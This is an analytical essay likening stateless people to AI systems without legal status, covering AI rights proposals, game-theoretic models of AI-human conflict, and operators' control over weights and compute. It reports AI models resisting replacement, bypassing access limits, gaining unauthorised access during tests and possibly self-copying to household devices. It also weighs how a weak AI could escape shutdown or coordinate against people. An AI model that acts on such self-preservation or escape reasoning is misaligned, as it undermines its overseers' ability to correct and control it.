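Hannah Arendt thought the stateless were in more danger than the oppressed. An oppressor usually wants something from the people he oppresses, and she wrote that even slaves had a place in society (quoted in For Work / Against Work). But she wrote that "nobody wants even to oppress" the stateless, and that their lives might be in danger if they remained superfluous. Disempowered citizens could end up in a similar position if their government stopped needing their work and then took away their citizenship.

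In *The Conditions of 'Savages'?*, Michiel Bot criticises Arendt for repeatedly comparing stateless people to "savages" and "barbarians", and draws attention to stateless people's own political action. Some have organised and won back their rights, though usually in countries where the government obeyed the courts.

### The decree of 25 November 1941

Nazi Germany made the loss of citizenship an administrative routine. A 1935 law had taken away Jews' political rights but left them German nationals. The Eleventh Decree under that law, dated 25 November 1941, took away the nationality of Jews who lived abroad or later moved there, and gave their property to the state. Within days, the Interior Ministry ruled that occupied Poland and the occupied Soviet territories counted as abroad.

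For a Jewish woman in Berlin whom the police had chosen for deportation to Riga, the decree worked as follows.

1. The police ordered her to list her possessions and report for a train.
2. When the train crossed the border, the law treated her as having moved abroad, although the police had forced her to go.
3. She stopped being German at that moment, without a hearing.
4. Her savings, furniture and any pension passed to the state.

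According to a judgment of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the decree left decisions about confiscating living Jews' property to the chief of the Security Police. His organisation also ran the deportations, so it decided whether the people it deported had lost their property.

On 27 November, German police put about 1,000 Berlin Jews on a train to Riga, and German forces shot nearly all of them on arrival. The decree also covered well over 200,000 Jews who had already fled Germany. Auschwitz was in territory that Germany had annexed, so Jews sent there had not technically gone abroad, and officials used other laws to take their property.

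JTA's *Nazi Decree Removes Jews in Reich and Protectorate from Jurisdiction of Courts* reported another decree, under which police rather than courts punished Jews for offences, and the state took Jews' property when they died. The Allies later voided the decrees, as listed in *Recht Besatzungsmacht Deutschland* (1947), but by then most of the deportees were dead.

Germany would probably have murdered these people whatever their legal status, since it had begun killing Jews before the decree and killed millions who were citizens of conquered countries. But citizenship of a state that still functioned gave some protection. Germany deported about 76,000 Jews from France. Roughly two thirds of them were foreign or stateless, although more than half of the Jews in France were French citizens. In Budapest in 1944, Swedish and Swiss diplomats saved many thousands of Jews by giving them letters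 of protection that had little basis in law.

### Who is stateless now

About 4.5 million people were known to be stateless at the end of 2025, 3 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *UNHCR reports 129.4 million displaced and stateless people, down from 129.9* (2026). UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, thinks the true figure is much higher because many stateless groups go unregistered (Polskie Radio, 2026).

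The largest stateless group is the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar. UNHCR's *Global Trends Report 2025* (2026) puts their number at 1.8 million, or 41 per cent of the known stateless total, and about 1.2 million of them live in Bangladesh as refugees. Only 46,100 stateless people gained a nationality in 2025, about one in a hundred of the known total.

Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law excludes most Rohingya from full citizenship. Myanmar is still a member of the United Nations, even though its army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 2017.

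### Why a person's status is easier to take away

Other governments had a selfish reason to defend Ethiopia's borders, because their own borders might be threatened next. They have much less reason to defend a Rohingya farmer's citizenship. Their own citizens are no less secure when Myanmar refuses to recognise him, and if they insisted that he belonged somewhere, they might have to take him in. They also want to keep their power to decide who belongs. Arendt quotes a jurist's view that sovereignty is nowhere more absolute than in matters of "emigration, naturalization, nationality, and expulsion".

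A person's legal status depends mainly on one government. That government grants the status and runs the courts and police that enforce it, but it may also be what threatens the person. The rule against interfering in other states protects a weak country from its neighbours, but it also makes it harder for those neighbours to help the people who live there.

International courts exist partly to fill this gap, and they sometimes succeed. In 1992, newly independent Slovenia removed about 25,000 people, mostly from other parts of the former Yugoslavia, from its register of permanent residents. Many lost their jobs, health insurance and right to stay. Some of them organised and sued, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour. Slovenia then set up a scheme that paid people €50 for each month they had been off the register.

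The Dominican Republic responded differently. In 2013, its highest constitutional court took citizenship from well over 100,000 people, most of them of Haitian descent, by applying a new interpretation of the citizenship rules retroactively to 1929. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against the country in 2014. Two weeks later, the Dominican court declared the country had never validly accepted the international court's authority. The government did restore some people's papers under a law passed that year, after protests at home and abroad.

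Neither international court has its own police. Slovenia, a small member of the European Union, had strong reasons to comply because its reputation and trade depended on other members. A government with automated factories and police might care much less about such pressure.

The Rohingya could not take Myanmar to the International Court of Justice, because only states can bring cases there. The Gambia, a West African country of fewer than three million people, brought one in 2019. In 2020, the court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya from genocide. So a weak state could use its legal status on behalf of people who had none, but it could not make Myanmar let them go home safely.

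Asylum can save people without their government's consent. According to UNRIC's *UN Refugee Agency*, about 5.4 million people escaped violence and persecution in 2025 by going abroad. But about 9 million asylum seekers were waiting for decisions at the end of the year, and government programmes resettled only 81,800 refugees, down from 188,000 in 2024. Arendt saw the same weakness between the wars, when asylum had worked for a few political exiles but could not cope with millions of people. Asylum is therefore much better protection for one dissident than for the whole population of a large country.

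### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

AI systems have no legal status. Under present law, they are software that someone owns, as Salib and Goldstein explain in a June 2026 *Virginia Law Review* article. The owner may copy, alter or delete a system, and courts and police would act against anyone who tried to stop the owner. An AI with its own goals would therefore have the legal system against it. Salib and Goldstein call this a state of nature because the law does not protect the AI, even though governments still exist.

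The model concerns AIs of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with ours. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. For an AI, it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

| | People ignore AIs | People attack AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs ignore people | 3,000 each | AIs get 0, people get 5,000 |
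| AIs attack people | AIs get 5,000, people get 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

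Salib and Goldstein think AI companies would start such a conflict for ordinary commercial reasons. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company benefits from replacing the first AI, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted would not reliably help on its own either. Suppose that right leads people to exploit AIs instead of destroying them, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. There is peace, because the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this peace would be impossible. People would have to give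 the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. AIs would also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that left them so much worse off.

Salib and Goldstein propose three other rights, which companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue over harm. An AI that wanted computing time could then offer to design a vaccine in return. Both parties would keep the bargain because a contract would let either go to court if the other took what it was promised and gave nothing back. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue so that nobody could extract better terms by threatening to destroy it.

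A contract between humans and AI systems not to exterminate each other could not be enforced, because the side that broke it and won could destroy the court. But a court can enforce a trade of computing time for a vaccine, and the two sides can repeat such trades indefinitely. If each side gains 3 units per trade, both will have gained 5,001 units after 1,667 trades, more than either could have gained by attacking.

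This calculation leaves out impatience. More trades can make up for impatience only if the parties are very patient, although Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less to a party than the one before, the total cannot exceed 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, however long the trading lasts. The total can pass 5,000 only if the loss per trade is below 0.06 per cent. Larger trades would make peace easier to sustain.

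Even in the favourable case, a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights could help here too, by signalling that people intend to trade. They cite evidence from human conflicts, such as lower religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded, but in those cities each side still had something the other wanted.

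They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because an AI could use any of these to become much stronger. They would also attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. An AI that owned property could lose it for breaking the rules, so punishment would begin to work.

The proposal does not cover the most capable AIs. If an AI could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade, rights would make no difference, and Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way". They expect most AIs in the short and medium term to fall in the middle range of capability, and argue that comparative advantage could give even some superintelligent AIs a reason to trade. Mohseni doubts that institutions of this kind would hold once an AI gained more from theft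 than from trade.

### Laws and arguments against AI personhood

Some legislatures have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and natural features. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property, one of the three rights Salib and Goldstein consider essential. Contract, property and injury law in the United States is mostly state law, so their proposal would need changes in many states at once.

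In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, so that they could be liable for damage. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against this, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

Pope Leo XIV also opposes the idea. In October 2026, he said that AI rights could obscure human responsibility.

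A serious practical worry is that legal status for AI systems could let companies avoid paying for the harm their AIs cause. Suppose an AI owns $10,000 and causes $1 million of damage. If the victim can sue only the AI, they can recover at most $10,000, and the company that built it avoids paying the other $990,000. Companies would then have a reason to give risky work to AIs with little money. Lawmakers could keep the company liable as well, or require insurance, but they would have to decide how far a company should answer for an AI that it can no longer lawfully control.

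Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve rights, so it is separate from Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's question of what would make an AI a person in the moral sense. Even an opponent who thinks no AI deserves anything would have to answer Salib and Goldstein's claim that contracts would make people safer.

### When the strongest party enforces the law

If AIs had the rights Salib and Goldstein propose, people would still write the laws, run the courts and command the police. An AI would have to trust them not to repeal its rights once it had delivered the vaccine. Salib and Goldstein reply that judges and officials usually follow the written law and that changing it is slow, so rights can affect behaviour even if people might later regret them. Many companies with valuable AI contracts would also have reason to oppose repeal, much as African governments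 had reason to oppose changes to each other's borders.

If AIs became more powerful than people, people would rely on rules that the AIs could ignore. A farmer's title to his land would give him little protection if the machines that enforced court orders obeyed an AI or a president who wanted the land.

The United States had recognised the Cherokee by treaty as a nation with its own land. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it, and in 1838 federal troops began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west. By a common estimate, some 4,000 died. No foreign government intervened. In 2021, an Oklahoma court ruled that Congress had never abolished the reservation the United States had promised the Cherokee in the west, so their legal status outlasted the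 administration that had expelled them.

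## What AI systems have in place of territory, population and army

The Cherokee outlasted the administration that expelled them because they remained a people, with families, towns and a government in Oklahoma. An AI actor weaker than the states around it would have none of these. The nearest equivalents would be the chips and data centres it runs on, its weights (the file of numbers, produced by training, that determines how it behaves), its running copies, any money it can spend, and people willing to run it. Present AI systems are at best partial examples of AI actors because they mostly do tasks that people give them, but an AI with its own goals would need the same things.

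### Who owns the machines

An AI model does nothing unless a computer is running it, and the most capable models need very expensive computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, estimates that the largest site, at New Carlisle in Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The next largest sites are Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. Companies control all three sites. About 80 per cent of such power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could be wrong.

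AI companies often run their models at sites they do not own. Amazon built New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses it. A second list from Epoch AI names SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. To keep running, a Claude model would therefore need the consent of both Anthropic and the companies that supply the computers, much as Estonia would depend on its neighbours if it rented all its land from them.

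### Closed weights and public weights

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret and sells access to the model, so it can withdraw a version of Claude whenever it likes. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Users who still wanted the model could complain, but they couldn't run it themselves because they had no copy of it.

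The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in early November 2026 for anyone to download. Moonshot cannot recall the copies, so it had to make any changes it wanted in all of them before the release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before the release. Moonshot can still set legal conditions. The licence of its previous model, Kimi K3, required hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially (quoted in Willison, 2026).

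Running a downloaded model takes much more hardware than storing it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers in the file. Even at half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, which nearly fills eight top-end chips with 192 gigabytes each. A hobbyist can keep the file on a cheap hard drive but needs someone else's hardware to run the model at a useful speed.

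The owner of the hardware can refuse to let an AI system use it, and governments can pressure the owner to do so. According to TechNode, Oracle reportedly cancelled a $7 billion deal to lease AI chips to Tencent under American pressure. Tencent, one of China's largest companies, can look for chips elsewhere, but an AI with no company or country supporting it would find that much harder.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has one protection that Claude lacks. Huawei has announced that its own chips can run the model, so neither the American nor the Chinese government could stop people from using it without the other's help. This is a form of outside balance, like the rivalry between Britain and France that helped Siam. But Siam's king and diplomats could play the two powers off against each other, whereas the United States and China could make a deal about Kimi without consulting it.

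| Asset | Claude (closed weights) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (public weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Anthropic and its suppliers control them | Anyone with enough suitable chips can provide them |
| Weights | Anthropic holds them | Everyone who has downloaded them holds them |
| Running copies | Anthropic can stop them all | Each host can stop only its own |
| Money | Anthropic and its customers control it | Hosts and users control it |
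| Supporters | They can petition Anthropic | They can run the model if they can afford to |

### Running copies, money and supporters

Plenty of people will run a public model while it is useful to them. In July 2026, Willison found seven providers already offering Kimi K3, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $15 per million it writes. A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second would produce 4.32 million a day, which would cost about $65 plus the charge for whatever it read. If its work is worth more than that, someone will probably pay to keep it running. Once a better model costs the same, providers have little reason to keep the old one.

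Money could help an AI get through a period when nobody wanted its work. AI systems cannot own property under present law, but software can control a cryptocurrency account. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot, though its developer, Andy Ayrey, managed the account. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, imagines that future AIs might pool their money through digital banks without a human government's help. But an AI can spend money only while it is running, and whoever runs the computer that stores its password can usually spend the money too.

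### Whether a stored model has survived

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

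The first reason Anthropic gave for storing old models instead of deleting them was safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, usually by ethical means, but it misbehaved when the test left it no other option. A model that expects to be stored might have less reason to resist. So a model that could cause trouble gets slightly better treatment, much as the Finnish army gave the Soviet Union a reason to settle for less than all of Finland.

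Stored weights cannot pursue goals, so a model in storage is not an AI actor, although it might become one again. In this respect it resembles Estonia under Soviet rule. The model would fare better in one way, because its restored weights would be identical to the originals, while many Estonians died before 1991. But it would lack any notes and memories its copies had built up, unless someone had saved those too. Also, some Estonians wanted their state back throughout the Soviet period and could eventually act on it, whereas weights stay in storage until somebody else decides to run them. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* similarly calls the promise to preserve weights a good precedent but expresses doubt that it directly protects a model.

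Claude Opus 3 has done better than most retired models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, partly because many users loved it. When the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections, the company gave it a newsletter. Staff review each essay before posting it, but have said they will not edit any and will rarely veto one. The cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, so Anthropic has not promised the same to other models. Like the possessions of Hume's imaginary creatures, Opus 3's newsletter and continued availability depend on others' permission.

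The promise to keep weights may also not protect the models that most need it. *On model weight preservation* imagines an AI with dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. The essay argues that Anthropic must be able to shut such an AI down quickly, and that keeping its weights afterwards might be reckless because someone could steal them or the AI could smuggle them out. This seems right from a human point of view, but it means an AI loses the protection when people become afraid enough of it. Nobody outside Anthropic could easily force the company to keep the promise, either.

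### How operators respond to incidents

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on access to data. The company judged the real-world effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations. Anthropic could do this by changing its own settings, whereas a state that wanted to cut another country off from world trade would need ships or the cooperation of other governments.

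Operators have also used stronger measures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some training or releases and slowing others, but neither was stopping. Revenue and competition with each other give both companies good reasons to continue. Those reasons protect AI development much more than any one model, because a company can earn the same money from that model's successor.

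However, an operator has to notice a problem before it can respond. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe. The Stasi never had such complete records of what people said and did. But Claude was not hiding in these tests, so they are weak evidence about how quickly an operator would catch an AI that was hiding.

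Some AIs may eventually depend less on operators. Anthropic has reported experiments suggesting that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart TVs. A model that could do this would not need a willing host, but it would have to manage with very little computing power, much as people who fled to the hills of Southeast Asia gave up good rice land to escape taxes. The models most capable of outwitting their operators are far too large to run on such devices.

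### Goldstein's missing points of similarity

States at war often limit the fighting, for example by sparing cities or not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein asks whether AIs and humans could do the same, and models the choice as this game. Each number is what one side gets, depending on what the other does.

| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| This side limits the war | 0.4 | 0 |
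| This side fights a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but neither wants to do so alone. Suppose one side thinks its enemy will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 0.4q to it, and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is more than a half.

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can reach this level of confidence without talking, because some stopping points are obvious to both. In war, these include coastlines and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Such limits work better when each side can retaliate in kind. If a government spares enemy civilians, for example, the enemy has a reason to spare that government's civilians.

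Goldstein thinks many of these points would be missing in a war between AIs and humans. AIs might have no civilians, since any of them could take on military work. They might have no cities or farmland for an enemy to spare. Their data centres might be inside human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people. Distance weakens an army but has little effect on software, and germs have none.

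He suggests deliberately creating some points of similarity. One idea, which he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster, so that both sides know what they would lose by attacking. This would restrain an AI only if it could not move. An AI with copies in twenty countries might be willing to lose one cluster in order to destroy a city.

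The argument also assumes that neither side is overwhelmingly stronger. Goldstein notes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to people who step on anthills, because conflict does less damage as the gap in power grows. In the bargaining model he uses, two sides fight over a pot of resources. The stronger side wins with probability p, and war destroys a fraction d of the pot, so the stronger side can expect to get p(1 − d) of the pot by fighting. If p is 70 per cent and d is 20 per cent, it expects 0.56 and would leave its opponent up to 0.44 to avoid war. If p is 99.9 per cent and d is 0.1 per cent, it expects 0.998 and would leave at most 0.002.

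Current AI systems are much closer to the second case, with humans as the stronger side. When Anthropic cut off Claude's web access, it did not have to consider whether Claude might successfully resist.

### A country for AI systems

Goldstein's boldest suggestion is to give AIs a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica. If war broke out, both sides could fight over the border instead of trying to destroy each other. A democratic AI state might also be less likely to go to war with human democracies, since democracies almost never fight one another.

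Territory would help an AI most against its present operators. If AIs owned their data centres and power stations, no company could shut them down by changing a setting. To shut them down, a government would have to send troops or missiles and worry about how other governments would react.

In a missile attack, though, territory would mostly provide a target. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centres are easy to find in satellite images because of their enormous cooling equipment. A site in Antarctica would stand out even more, and an attacker could destroy it without killing anybody. Goldstein sees data centres in human cities as an obstacle to limiting a war, but they may be the safest place for a weak AI because people rarely bomb their own cities. Bull thought that states survive partly because defeating one takes many attacks. A state that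 consisted of three large buildings in Antarctica might be destroyed within hours.

An AI state in Antarctica would not be self-sufficient either. A site like New Carlisle, including its supporting equipment, needs roughly 1,240 megawatts at full power. A diesel plant producing that much all year would burn about 2.7 billion litres of fuel, all of it brought by ship. Nuclear reactors would reduce the deliveries, but the AIs would still need replacement chips from factories in Taiwan or elsewhere. Any country that could stop the ships could gradually shut the state down without firing on it.

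An AI state in Antarctica would also have difficulty gaining recognition, because seven countries claim parts of the continent and a treaty signed in 1959 bars new claims. If governments agreed to make an exception, they might defend the new state's borders to protect their own, as African governments did for Ethiopia. Without such an agreement, an AI state would be more like Nagorno-Karabakh, which fell in about a day even though it had an army.

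Territory therefore looks most useful in Goldstein's main case, where AIs are about as powerful as human states and both sides want a boundary to stop at. A much weaker AI would need other protections before it could hold any territory. Goldstein also proposes giving AIs political and legal rights in existing countries, so that they identify with those countries instead of a new AI government. This would be hard to combine with an AI state, which would give AIs somewhere else to be loyal to.

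### Whether copies form a people

A thousand copies of an AI are something like a population, since some can work while others keep watch, and people can replace any copy that fails. But human sentries are useful partly because they make different mistakes. If a trick has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of three independent guards, it has a one in a thousand chance of fooling all three. Three identical copies that see the same thing will probably all respond the same way, so the chance of fooling all three stays close to 10 per cent. Spinoza's reason for thinking a state safer than a person therefore applies only partly to copies, because they do not all need to sleep but may all be fooled by the same trick.

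Copies of a model share weights, but they are not necessarily loyal to one another. Two companies can use the same model to negotiate against each other, and each copy will normally work for the company that instructs it. When Anthropic had Claude review transcripts of other copies' behaviour, the reviewing copies again found the four incidents that the company already knew about, rather than covering them up. This is only weak evidence of how copies would behave if they had strong goals in common and expected to benefit from silence.

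AIs might become more like a people by acting together. Goldstein describes how they might begin with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits them all, organise police to protect one another, and finally collect taxes. Nearly every step requires AIs to control computers or money that people control now. A company facing a strike by AI workers could restore an earlier version of the model or switch to a competitor's, which is much easier than replacing an entire human workforce.

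He recommends building AIs that think in very different ways, to make collective action by them less likely. Schelling observed that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. A mixed group of AIs would have more trouble coordinating than identical copies would, but it would also be harder to defeat all at once, because a trick that worked on one AI might not work on the rest. An AI population that wanted to survive would have to give up some ability to coordinate to gain that protection, or the reverse.

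### When weaker AIs could balance a stronger one

Weak states sometimes combine against a strong one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposed that AIs could do the same with human help, and called this coalition an AI Leviathan. He took the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups unite against would-be bullies, helped by weapons that let a small person kill a large one. As Hendrycks noted, the coalition can succeed only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined.

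Suppose four AIs have strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10. The three weaker ones have a combined strength of 60, so together they can outmatch the strongest. If the AI with 20 stays out, the other two have only 40 and can only match it. Even if all three join, their advantage may not last. If the strongest AI grows by 10 per cent a month and the others by 5 per cent, it overtakes all of them together in the ninth month. A coalition that waits for proof of bad intentions might therefore wait too long.

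It is hard to say how close the world is to this limit. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts, much less than the 1,770 megawatts of the next two combined. But one company can use many sites, and an AI could become stronger by finding a better way to use the chips it already has.

A coalition against the strongest AI won't necessarily protect its weakest member. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance of power among themselves by dividing Poland, and several strong AIs might settle a dispute by dividing a weak one's chips. A weak AI would be safer if the rest of the coalition needed its help to stay ahead of the strongest AI.

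Hendrycks warned that AIs that can cooperate against a dangerous AI can also cooperate against humans, and that people may have little to offer advanced AIs in return for their loyalty. Assadi's later argument for AI property rights depends on there being many AIs that cannot coordinate perfectly. So the AIs would have to coordinate well enough to stop a dominant one but not well enough to agree to take everyone else's property. If people could not judge this themselves, they would have to ask other AIs to watch any such coalition, much as Anthropic already asks Claude to read Claude's transcripts.
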